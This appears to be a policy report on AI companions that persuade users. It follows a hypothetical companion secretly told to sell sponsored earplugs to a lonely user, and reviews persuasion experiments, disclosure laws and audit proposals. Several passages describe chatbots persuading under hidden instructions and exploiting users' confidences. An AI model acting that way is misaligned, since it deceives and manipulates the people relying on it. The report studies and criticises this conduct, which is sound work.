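The reward model in the last row is an example of post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from general text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, about eight times the gain from tailoring.

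Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments. If the same fact persuades a student and a retired nurse about equally, tailoring the argument to each of them adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and the gain from tailoring was about as large as that for one and a half extra claims.

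The debate result doesn't contradict this. The formula used for the bookshop result puts the effect of personal details in the debate at 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. In the UK campaign experiment, which also used 100-point scales, a standard deviation was about 27 points, so a gain of 0.43 points would be about 0.02 standard deviations. The smaller debate study could easily have produced its result even if the true effect was that small.

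### A plain assistant that persuaded more

Tailoring can fail to help at all. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK about an invented city's plan for a flood barrier, so that no one could already have an opinion on it. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts out of 100.

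They then talked to an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone. For one group, it explained them through analogies with each person's job, studies or hobbies. For a second, it added greetings, praise and emojis. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. People's decisions hardly differed between the groups. In each group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

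Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references and praise may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them. They also point out that the tailored answers were about 21 words longer and that the extra analogies contained no information about floods. When they adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. So the experiment is better evidence that tailoring doesn't always help than that it does harm.

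Two kinds of trust predicted persuasion, in opposite directions. People who rated the assistant as more competent lost more confidence in the experts, but among people who rated its competence equally, those with more emotional trust (roughly, how comfortable they felt relying on it) lost less. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed either kind of trust. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because it had persuaded them.

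### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. The 81% in the debate experiment comes from comparing a tailored AI with a human. Hackenburg and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues both compared tailored AI with untailored AI, and neither group found a large benefit from tailoring.

The studies also used different personal data. Someone's opinion and their reasons for it are much better clues to what would convince them than their age or party. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models those reasons, so poor data can't fully explain the small gain. Yazan and colleagues used jobs and hobbies only to change how the assistant explained its arguments.

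The task may also matter. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the person may have been more important. Conversations in the larger study averaged seven turns, so a model could present many facts and tailoring had less to add.

All three studies set the topic in advance, so they tested whether a model argues better when it knows the user, but not whether it can better choose what to argue for. Juno could recommend earplugs to Ines, who can't sleep, and running shoes to someone training for a race. The bookshop chatbots similarly tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes. A gain of 5% therefore probably understates what a seller gets from knowing the user.

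### What several days of memory change

A companion also learns about its user gradually. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. People felt closer to the AI each day, but personalisation did not speed this up.

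Memory may have made people reveal more, though. The number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose by about 0.16 per session with the version that had no memory and by 0.25 with the version that did. People who used the version with memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a later task. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they need repeating. If they hold up, memory gives the operator more material to tailor with, and users may regret having shared more.

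Hidden persuasion was weak in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, even though the chatbot was familiar with the user. Participants who already used AI were asked to bring a document from their usual chatbot so the new one could pick up their preferences. The hidden persuasion moved people who trusted the new chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance. But every group had the same personalisation, so the experiment can't show what personalisation added.

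### Where the data came from

Online advertisers have faced the question of disclosure for longer, because many platforms let people ask why they are seeing an ad. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, found that the effect of the answer depends on where the data came from. They first asked 149 people to rate 30 ways of choosing ads on Facebook. People found ads based on their activity on the same site more acceptable (4.58 out of 7) than ads based on their activity on other sites (3.05). They also preferred ads based on what they had said about themselves (4.08) to ads based on what the company had guessed (3.11).

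Two experiments then showed people an ad with or without an explanation. In the first, 449 people browsed films and saw an ad for an online bookshop. In the second, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an art gallery.

| Explanation beside the ad | Interest in the advertised shop (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Bookshop: none | 3.87 |
| Bookshop: your clicks on this site | 3.56 (could be chance) |
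| Bookshop: your clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Gallery: none | 2.96 |
| Gallery: what you stated about yourself | 3.10 (could be chance) |
| Gallery: what we inferred about you | 2.52 |

The drops for the two unwelcome sources were about 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. In separate tests, people expected the ads to suit them about equally well whatever the source, so poor targeting doesn't explain the drops. People who saw an unwelcome source gave more weight to privacy and less to the benefits of personalisation. Learning about acceptable tailoring had no clear negative effect.

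Telling people about the tailoring could even help on a site they trusted. Kim and colleagues changed the heading above product suggestions on a loyalty scheme's website with 9,079 users. "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with plain "Recommended". On a second scheme's site, with 1,862 users, "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised it from 0.08 to 0.12, though people spent no more money. The researchers did not vary trust, so something else about loyalty schemes may explain the gains. They measured interest and clicks throughout, and did not ask whether people trusted the company less afterwards.

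### Something told in confidence

Kim and colleagues think people judge websites by the rules they apply to friends. Someone may happily tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but object if one of them tells the other. She may also object if a friend guesses it and says so. The table applies these rules to Juno, using invented notices.

| Source | Notice | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
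| Her request | "You asked Juno about earplugs." | Little objection |
| A guess | "You write late at night, so you may sleep badly." | Less interest |
| Another company | "You bought sleeping tablets at a partner pharmacy." | Less interest, perhaps much less |
| A confidence | "You told Juno about the tourists upstairs." | Hard to predict |

The advertising research suggests that the last notice should be acceptable, because Ines stated the fact herself in the same app. But she told Juno for sympathy, and the operator used it to sell her something. If she thinks of Juno as a friend and the operator as an outsider, this looks like a friend passing on a secret. The information would then feel more like data from another site, even though it never left the app. Kim and colleagues say they did not test the sensitivity or confidentiality of the data, so this is an extrapolation from their results.

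Companions also combine what users tell them with what they infer. When Day's users read the profiles it had built from their chats, they saw conclusions they had never stated. Juno's operator could truthfully say that a recommendation used only what Ines had written, although the software had inferred from her messages that she was lonely. A notice that said "based on your chats" would leave out that inference, which is probably what she would mind most.

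### Telling people about the tailoring

Two of the chatbot studies suggest that people can accept tailoring they know about. Yazan and colleagues told participants in the tailored groups that the assistant would use their occupation, studies and hobbies, and the assistant mentioned their background in its answers. These participants' trust was not detectably lower. However, nobody told them, even afterwards, that the assistant had instructions to argue against the experts, whereas Ines would learn about both the tailoring and the persuasive goal.

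In the five-day study, the profiles came from a questionnaire that had looked like an eligibility check, so participants might not have expected the researchers to use their answers this way. Participants noticed that the AI knew about them, but they found it no creepier than the version without personal data, and their regret about sharing information was not significantly higher. They gave these ratings before the researchers explained the three versions, and the AI wasn't selling anything.

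After the first session of that study, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that they may have found the personalisation intrusive. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, and it still scored almost as low as the version with a profile. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may be due to the different instructions they gave the personalised versions.

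*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that directly tested a warning on political ads, with 1,767 participants in total. Software matched ads to how open people were to new experiences. Each person rated five mismatched ads, five matched ads and five matched ads with a pop-up. In the later two experiments, the pop-up said that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

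| Experiment | Advantage of matched ads (1–5 scale) | Reduction with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| Second | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| Third | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-ups had no meaningful effect, because each reduction was well below 0.126 points, the most they treated as negligible. But 0.126 points is more than half the advantage of matching in every experiment. A rough average of the three experiments suggests that the pop-ups removed about a quarter of that advantage. They did little to make the ads less persuasive overall, partly because matching had added so little.

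The pop-up may also have worked as a recommendation, since you might like an ad written to appeal to you. Participants knew that the matching used their answers to earlier surveys on the same platform, a kind of source people tend to accept. They also rated how persuasive the ads seemed, which may differ from how much the ads changed their minds. A companion that repeated something its user had told it in confidence could provoke a much stronger reaction than a warning about writing style.

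### When tailoring costs more than it brings

Suppose that tailoring does offend people who find out. We can work out how many users an operator could lose before tailoring stopped paying. Using the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, an untailored conversation moves people by 8.5 points and a tailored one by 8.93. If a share *q* of users leave because of the tailoring, and the operator has no influence on those who leave, tailoring pays only while

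(1 − q) × 8.93 > 8.5, which means q < 4.8%.

If tailoring drove away more than about one in twenty of the users who would have stayed with untailored persuasion, the operator would persuade less in total than if it had never used the personal data.

An operator might still take the risk. Few users may find out, since hardly anyone in Tang and colleagues' experiment opened the window that could show them their advertising profile. Those who do find out may trust the companion less but still do what it suggests. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people found pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy but tended to give more to the charity they promoted. Knowing the user also helps an operator choose which product to offer, a benefit the 5% doesn't include.

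The operator could let Juno remember the tourists when it talks to Ines but not use them in anything it says for a sponsor. That would deal with the complaint that Juno had exploited a confidence. But if the 5% carries over to selling, the pitch would be only slightly weaker, and Ines would have little protection. If she decides that she bought the earplugs because Juno knew about her bad nights, she might feel safe once the operator promises to stop using that information, even though a pitch without personal details could have been almost as persuasive.

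## Whether rules should require disclosure of purpose or restrict the purpose

Suppose Ines, an adult, is lonely and has told her AI companion, Juno. An earplug maker pays Juno's operator a commission, and the operator has instructed Juno to recommend the earplugs, which cost about $30, without mentioning the payment. The newest laws mostly require the operator to tell Ines that Juno isn't human, which she already knows. Older consumer law is more likely to require the operator to disclose the commission, but doesn't clearly require it to disclose the instruction.

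### If Ines lives in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. According to the law firm Covington, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. In Ines's case, the provider is the company that offers Juno under its own name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duty works. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, they cover AI companions but not recommender systems, which don't hold a conversation. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on July 20 and planned to adopt them formally once the translations were ready.

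Providers don't have to give the notice if it is obvious to the average consumer that they are talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the UK campaign experiment knew this without a label, so Juno's operator might argue that it owes Ines no notice. Either way, Article 50 doesn't require the operator to mention the commission.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some manipulation outright. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if people then make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to sell might well be deceptive, but selling someone $30 earplugs that probably work is hard to call a significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability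 or a specific social or economic situation, and ordinary loneliness doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

Consumer law protects Ines better. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business misleads people if it fails to disclose its commercial intent, that intent isn't already apparent, and the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Giving important information too late can also count as an omission, so before Ines decided to buy, the operator would have to make clear that the recommendation was paid for. The earplug maker could also be liable.

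Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure of intent, but a "Sponsored" tag that doesn't mention Juno's instructions would probably satisfy it.

The directive also bans undue influence. One sign of it is that a business exploits a misfortune it knows about and that is grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. The operator could hardly deny knowing that Ines is lonely, since Juno's memory contains her messages about it. A court would have to decide whether loneliness is grave enough.

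The directive might even apply to an operator that only wants longer sessions. Commission guidance from 2021 treats continuing to use an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a decision the directive protects. It is unclear whether this extends to a request like "Tell me about last night."

If a campaign for limits on holiday lets were paying Juno, the most relevant model would be Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain their main criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but its definition of political advertising includes political messages spread by any means, so a regulator might still try to apply it to a paid conversation.

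### If Ines lives in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has published endorsement guides that fit this case fairly well. Under the guides, endorsers should disclose any connection with the seller that would affect how much weight people give their recommendation, unless the audience already expects it. In 2023, the FTC revised the guides to make clear that an endorser can be something that only appears to be a person, such as a computer-generated influencer. Online disclosures should be almost impossible to miss. But the guides only explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices, and Ines can't sue under that ban herself.

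California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law applies only to bots used for these purposes, but an operator can comply by disclosing only that the bot is artificial. Juno's operator has already done that, so this law doesn't require it to disclose the commission.

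The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) added rules specifically for AI companions. An operator must tell adults that a companion is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled. People injured when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require operators to disclose sponsors or persuasive goals.

New York's first companion law, also from 2025, requires operators to make disclosures to adults more often, but not to disclose more. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and again every three hours. If Ines talked to Juno for an hour on 300 evenings a year, she would be reminded about 300 times that Juno isn't human, but the operator would not have to tell her that Juno earns a commission.

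Utah's rule suits Ines's case best, but it covers only mental health chatbots. These may advertise a product in conversation only if they identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or agreement behind it. The supplier also may not use what the person typed to choose the product or adapt the pitch. The law applies if a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. An operator that sells Juno as a friend could probably avoid the law, even if Ines tells Juno the same things she would tell a therapist.

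States can also use their general consumer protection laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. These laws would help Ines most if she asked Juno whether anyone was paying it and Juno said no.

### Laws written for children

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Much of the new protection is for minors. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* says both laws require operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI. Oregon's law also requires operators to stop companions from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors,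 while Washington's requires hourly reminders for minors.

California's second companion law comes closer to regulating a companion's purpose. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to label advertising shown to children and prohibits them from targeting it with personal information from a child's chats. They may still target ads using an interest in a product that the child expresses during the session. If Ines were 16, the operator could show her the advertisement because she asked where to buy earplugs, but not because she complained about the tourists.

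Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop companions from telling children that they need to return often or that they must buy something to keep the relationship going. By default, a child can use a companion for one hour at a time and two hours a day, which directly limits operators that want longer sessions. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

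Adults could benefit incidentally from protections meant for children, because an operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone most of those protections. If Juno's operator chose not to check ages, it would have to stop targeting advertising at Ines based on what she had confided.

The law also repeals the older requirement to tell known minors that they are talking to an AI and to remind them every three hours to take a break. The repeal has no delayed effective date, so it probably takes effect in January 2027, six months before the new notices begin.

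New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans features instead of requiring notices. From January 2027, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for minors. If Ines were 16, "You shouldn't have to put up with that noise" might be unlawful as a personal opinion, and "Tell me about last night" as an unsolicited question about her feelings. Juno could not use anything personal she had told it in an earlier session. But the law would allow a plain recommendation of the earplugs without any label, because none of the 12 prohibitions mentions advertising or sponsorship.

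### What operators must disclose, and what they needn't

| Rule | Identity | Sponsorship | Intent | When, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | By the first interaction; the provider |
| EU consumer law | No | Yes | Only that the aim is commercial | Before the user decides; the business |
| EU political advertising rules, if they apply | No | Yes | Only that the message is political, and how it was targeted | With the advertisement; its publisher |
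| FTC endorsement guides | No | Yes | No | With the recommendation; endorser and advertiser |
| California bot law | Yes, for deceptive sales or election bots | No | No | During the contact; whoever uses the bot |
| California SB 243 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | No | No | No set time for adults; the operator |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes | No | No | At the start and every three hours; the operator |
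| Utah, mental health chatbots | Yes | Yes | No | Before use, and with each advertisement; the supplier |
| Oregon and Washington, from 2027 | Yes | No | No | During use; the operator |
| California SB 1119, children, from July 2027 | Yes, repeatedly | Advertising label | No | During use; the operator |
| New York, 2026 law, minors, from 2027 | No notice, but a ban on seeming human | No | No | No notice required |

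None of these rules requires an operator to disclose that it has told a companion to persuade someone, or how. Yet a notice with this information halved the persuasive effect in the UK campaign experiment.

An operator that wants longer sessions has little to disclose because it has no sponsor to name. The clearest limits on its conduct protect only children.

A third gap is that most of the sponsorship rules let the operator delay disclosure until it has something to sell. Ines might confide in Juno for six months before the first labelled recommendation, and only then learn that the operator had intended to sell to her from the start.

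### The case for identity notices alone

Identity notices do have advantages. A regulator can check for one by opening the app, even a small company can afford one, and nobody has to define persuasion. A purpose notice requires a line between persuading and helping, which is hard to draw because helping someone can also mean trying to change what they do, as when Juno tells Ines to put her phone away at midnight.

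Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis prepared for California lawmakers, records that a coalition of trade associations called the bill too prescriptive and burdensome. A group representing startups said that small companies would bear disproportionate costs. Both groups were objecting to much broader duties than a purpose notice.

Identity notices can also correct mistakes where people can't tell who is speaking, as on the phone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their finding to direct chats and say that labels might still be useful on AI-generated social media posts. Some companion users may also lose track of what they are talking to after months of conversation, although a single-chat experiment can't show how often this happens.

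Perhaps the best argument for requiring disclosure only of identity is that other laws already deal with hidden payments. Those laws largely cover the earplugs case, at least on paper. They apply much less to an operator that wants longer sessions, or to an American campaign that pays Juno to argue for limits on holiday lets, because consumer law mostly protects people as buyers and Ines buys nothing in these cases.

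### Disclosing the purpose and checking it

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding the companion's intent and instructions to the AI notice, using the EU's political advertising rules as a model. They warn that such a notice could itself mislead users, who can only read what the operator chooses to report. They conclude that these notices should be binding and auditable.

Auditing is important because a false notice could be worse than none. If Juno's operator wrote "This companion has no commercial purpose", Ines would have less reason to be suspicious of the earplugs than if there were no notice.

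An auditor could start by checking the system prompt for a written instruction and the operator's contracts for a commission. If the goal came from training, the auditor would have to look at what the operator rewarded, such as sales or the length of conversations.

The auditor could then test the companion's behaviour by running the same simulated conversations with the sponsored version and an unsponsored one. Suppose that the unsponsored version recommends a certain brand in 20% of them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase to 30%, the auditor would need about

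7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290 conversations

with each version. Software could run these quickly and cheaply. A smaller bias would take more work, and an increase from 20% to 25% would require about 1,090 conversations per version.

Behavioural tests have limits. A simulated user with no history may not trigger the pitch that Juno would make to Ines after six months, so the auditor would also need to test companions with long, realistic memories. Without an unsponsored version, the auditor would have no clear standard of comparison. An operator could also change its instructions the day after the audit, unless the law required it to keep a record of every version.

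California's law for children doesn't require operators to declare a companion's purpose, so the audits it requires can't check one, but lawmakers could add that duty without inventing a new kind of audit. Larger operators must have an independent audit by 2029, or before first releasing a companion if that is later, and every two years after that. The audit covers the advertising rules, and the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary documents. The operator must publish a summary, but the full report stays confidential. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many specialised companion apps.

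Disclosure rules would also have to specify when the notice appears and who delivers it. Showing it before the first conversation would let users decide how much to confide, and repeating it when the companion makes a pitch would give them a chance to argue back. A banner from the operator would probably put less pressure on users to comply than an admission from the companion itself.

### When persuasion would help the user

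Purpose notices could also weaken persuasion that does people good. A public health service might use a chatbot to encourage vaccination, and a charity might use one to encourage donations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that governments and other institutions may find AI less attractive for reaching people if they have to disclose that they are trying to persuade.

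The objection is easier to assess with a little algebra. Suppose that persuasion by chatbots does total harm *H* and total good *B*, and that a notice removes the same share *s* of both. The net gain from the notice is

*s* × *H* − *s* × *B* = *s* × (*H* − *B*).

This is positive only if the persuasion does more harm than good. A notice that halves both the harm and the good would be a bad idea for a well-run vaccination service and a good idea for a market full of hidden commissions. The notice would be easier to justify if people resisted harmful persuasion more than helpful persuasion. For example, if it removed half of the harm but only a quarter of the good, it would be worth having whenever *H* was more than half of *B*.

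Lawmakers could therefore require purpose notices only where the operator or a sponsor gains from persuading the user. This would cover Juno's commission and probably exempt the vaccination service, but political campaigns would be harder to classify because most believe they are acting in the public interest. A user who asks a companion to help her stop smoking would not need the notice, because she chose the goal herself.

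Some people would reject this whole calculation because they believe Ines has a right to know that someone is trying to change her mind, even if the change would be good for her. The calculation also leaves out trust. A health service caught hiding its purpose might lose more support than it would have lost by disclosing that purpose from the start.

### Teaching people to recognise persuasion

Training might help people resist harmful persuasion without a notice in every conversation. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model. Participants predict the next word, imitate model answers and then choose the reply a reward model would prefer. Along the way, they write persuasive messages and learn how AI uses emotional appeals and personal details.

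The experiment included 274 American adults. About half took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from people without naming a cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting "Featured" hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had taken the tutorial. If half of the untrained people would have been persuaded, this would mean about 37% of the trained ones. The formula used for the bookshop result converts the odds ratio of 0.58 into

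ln(0.58) × √3 / π ≈ −0.30 standard deviations,

which is similar to the effect of the UK intent notice. But the interval runs from −0.58 to −0.02, so the real effect could be anywhere from large to negligible.

Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 after either the tutorial or the video, perhaps because both discussed AI's limitations. In the hotel task, trained people rated the chatbot more truthful than untrained people did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). People can apparently become harder to persuade without becoming more distrustful in general.

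Training may also make people more selective. Among those who paid anything, trained people gave more to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But this comparison leaves out people who paid nothing, and the tutorial may have changed who paid. Training also has a downside for good causes, since fewer trained people gave to the charity at all.

Another approach is to teach people why an assistant seems human. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave students online lessons about voice assistants such as Alexa. One module explained why people respond to technology socially, and the other taught students to recognise and avoid persuasion. Students became better at recognising persuasion attempts and saw the assistants as less human.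 Such lessons could be especially useful with companions, whose influence depends partly on seeming like a person. But the reported benefits concern what students knew and perceived, and may not carry over to what they buy.

Neither experiment tested people on a companion they had known for months. Ines might do well in a lesson about sympathetic sales pitches and still not think of it when Juno writes to her after a bad night.

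### Barring a purpose or requiring loyalty

Notices and training both rely on the user to resist persuasion. Ines would have to read the notice, recognize that it applies to Juno's sympathy, and then resist advice from something she relies on for company. Attached users may be the least able to do this. Two women in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, for example, suspected a commercial motive but kept using their companions. The alternative is to bar the operator from pursuing certain goals.

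One way to restrict the purpose is a duty of loyalty. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed one in 2021 for companies that hold people's personal data. It would bar these companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The idea draws on the duties that lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients.

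A strict duty of loyalty would probably prohibit the earplug commission, because it gives the operator a reason to recommend something that may not be best for Ines. A weaker duty might allow the commission if Juno would have recommended the same earplugs without it, which an auditor could check by comparing sponsored and unsponsored versions of Juno. Either duty would also apply to goals lawmakers hadn't thought of, such as keeping Ines up late to lengthen a session.

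This breadth is also the main problem, because operators would have to guess what a court would consider best for a user. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company earns its money from advertising, that loyalty will often conflict with loyalty to users. Operators might also replace the lost commissions with subscriptions, which some lonely users couldn't afford.

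California considered a less demanding rule and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 1119 included a general duty to ensure that companions posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but the enacted law does not (CalMatters, 2026). A June version also defined sycophancy partly by its purpose, as validating users mainly to keep them engaged. The final version instead covers praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". An auditor can judge that from a transcript, without proving why the operator built the companion that way. But the change also allows the moderate, well-timed sympathy that Juno uses.

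Lists of banned features are more definite than a general duty, but they can still be too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's prohibitions are somewhat undefined and don't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement from a New York employers' group, objects that the bill would effectively stop minors from using essential tools, including some for education and research. An adult like Ines may want a companion that remembers her and asks how she slept, and a law that banned these features to protect her from a commission would take away much of what she values. In the United States, a ban on political persuasion by companions would also face a serious constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

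Narrower bans avoid much of this. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues recommend restricting chatbot advertising in sensitive areas such as health and letting users control ads within the chat. Lawmakers could also extend two existing rules to adults who use companions. Utah's rule would stop operators from using private messages to choose or shape a sales pitch, and California's would stop companions from presenting a purchase as necessary to the relationship.

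These bans cover the uses of attachment that a notice is least likely to fix, and they don't require a court to decide what is best for Ines. Juno could still remember the tourists and ask about her night. The operator could still show her a labelled advertisement for earplugs, but it couldn't use what she had told Juno to choose it.
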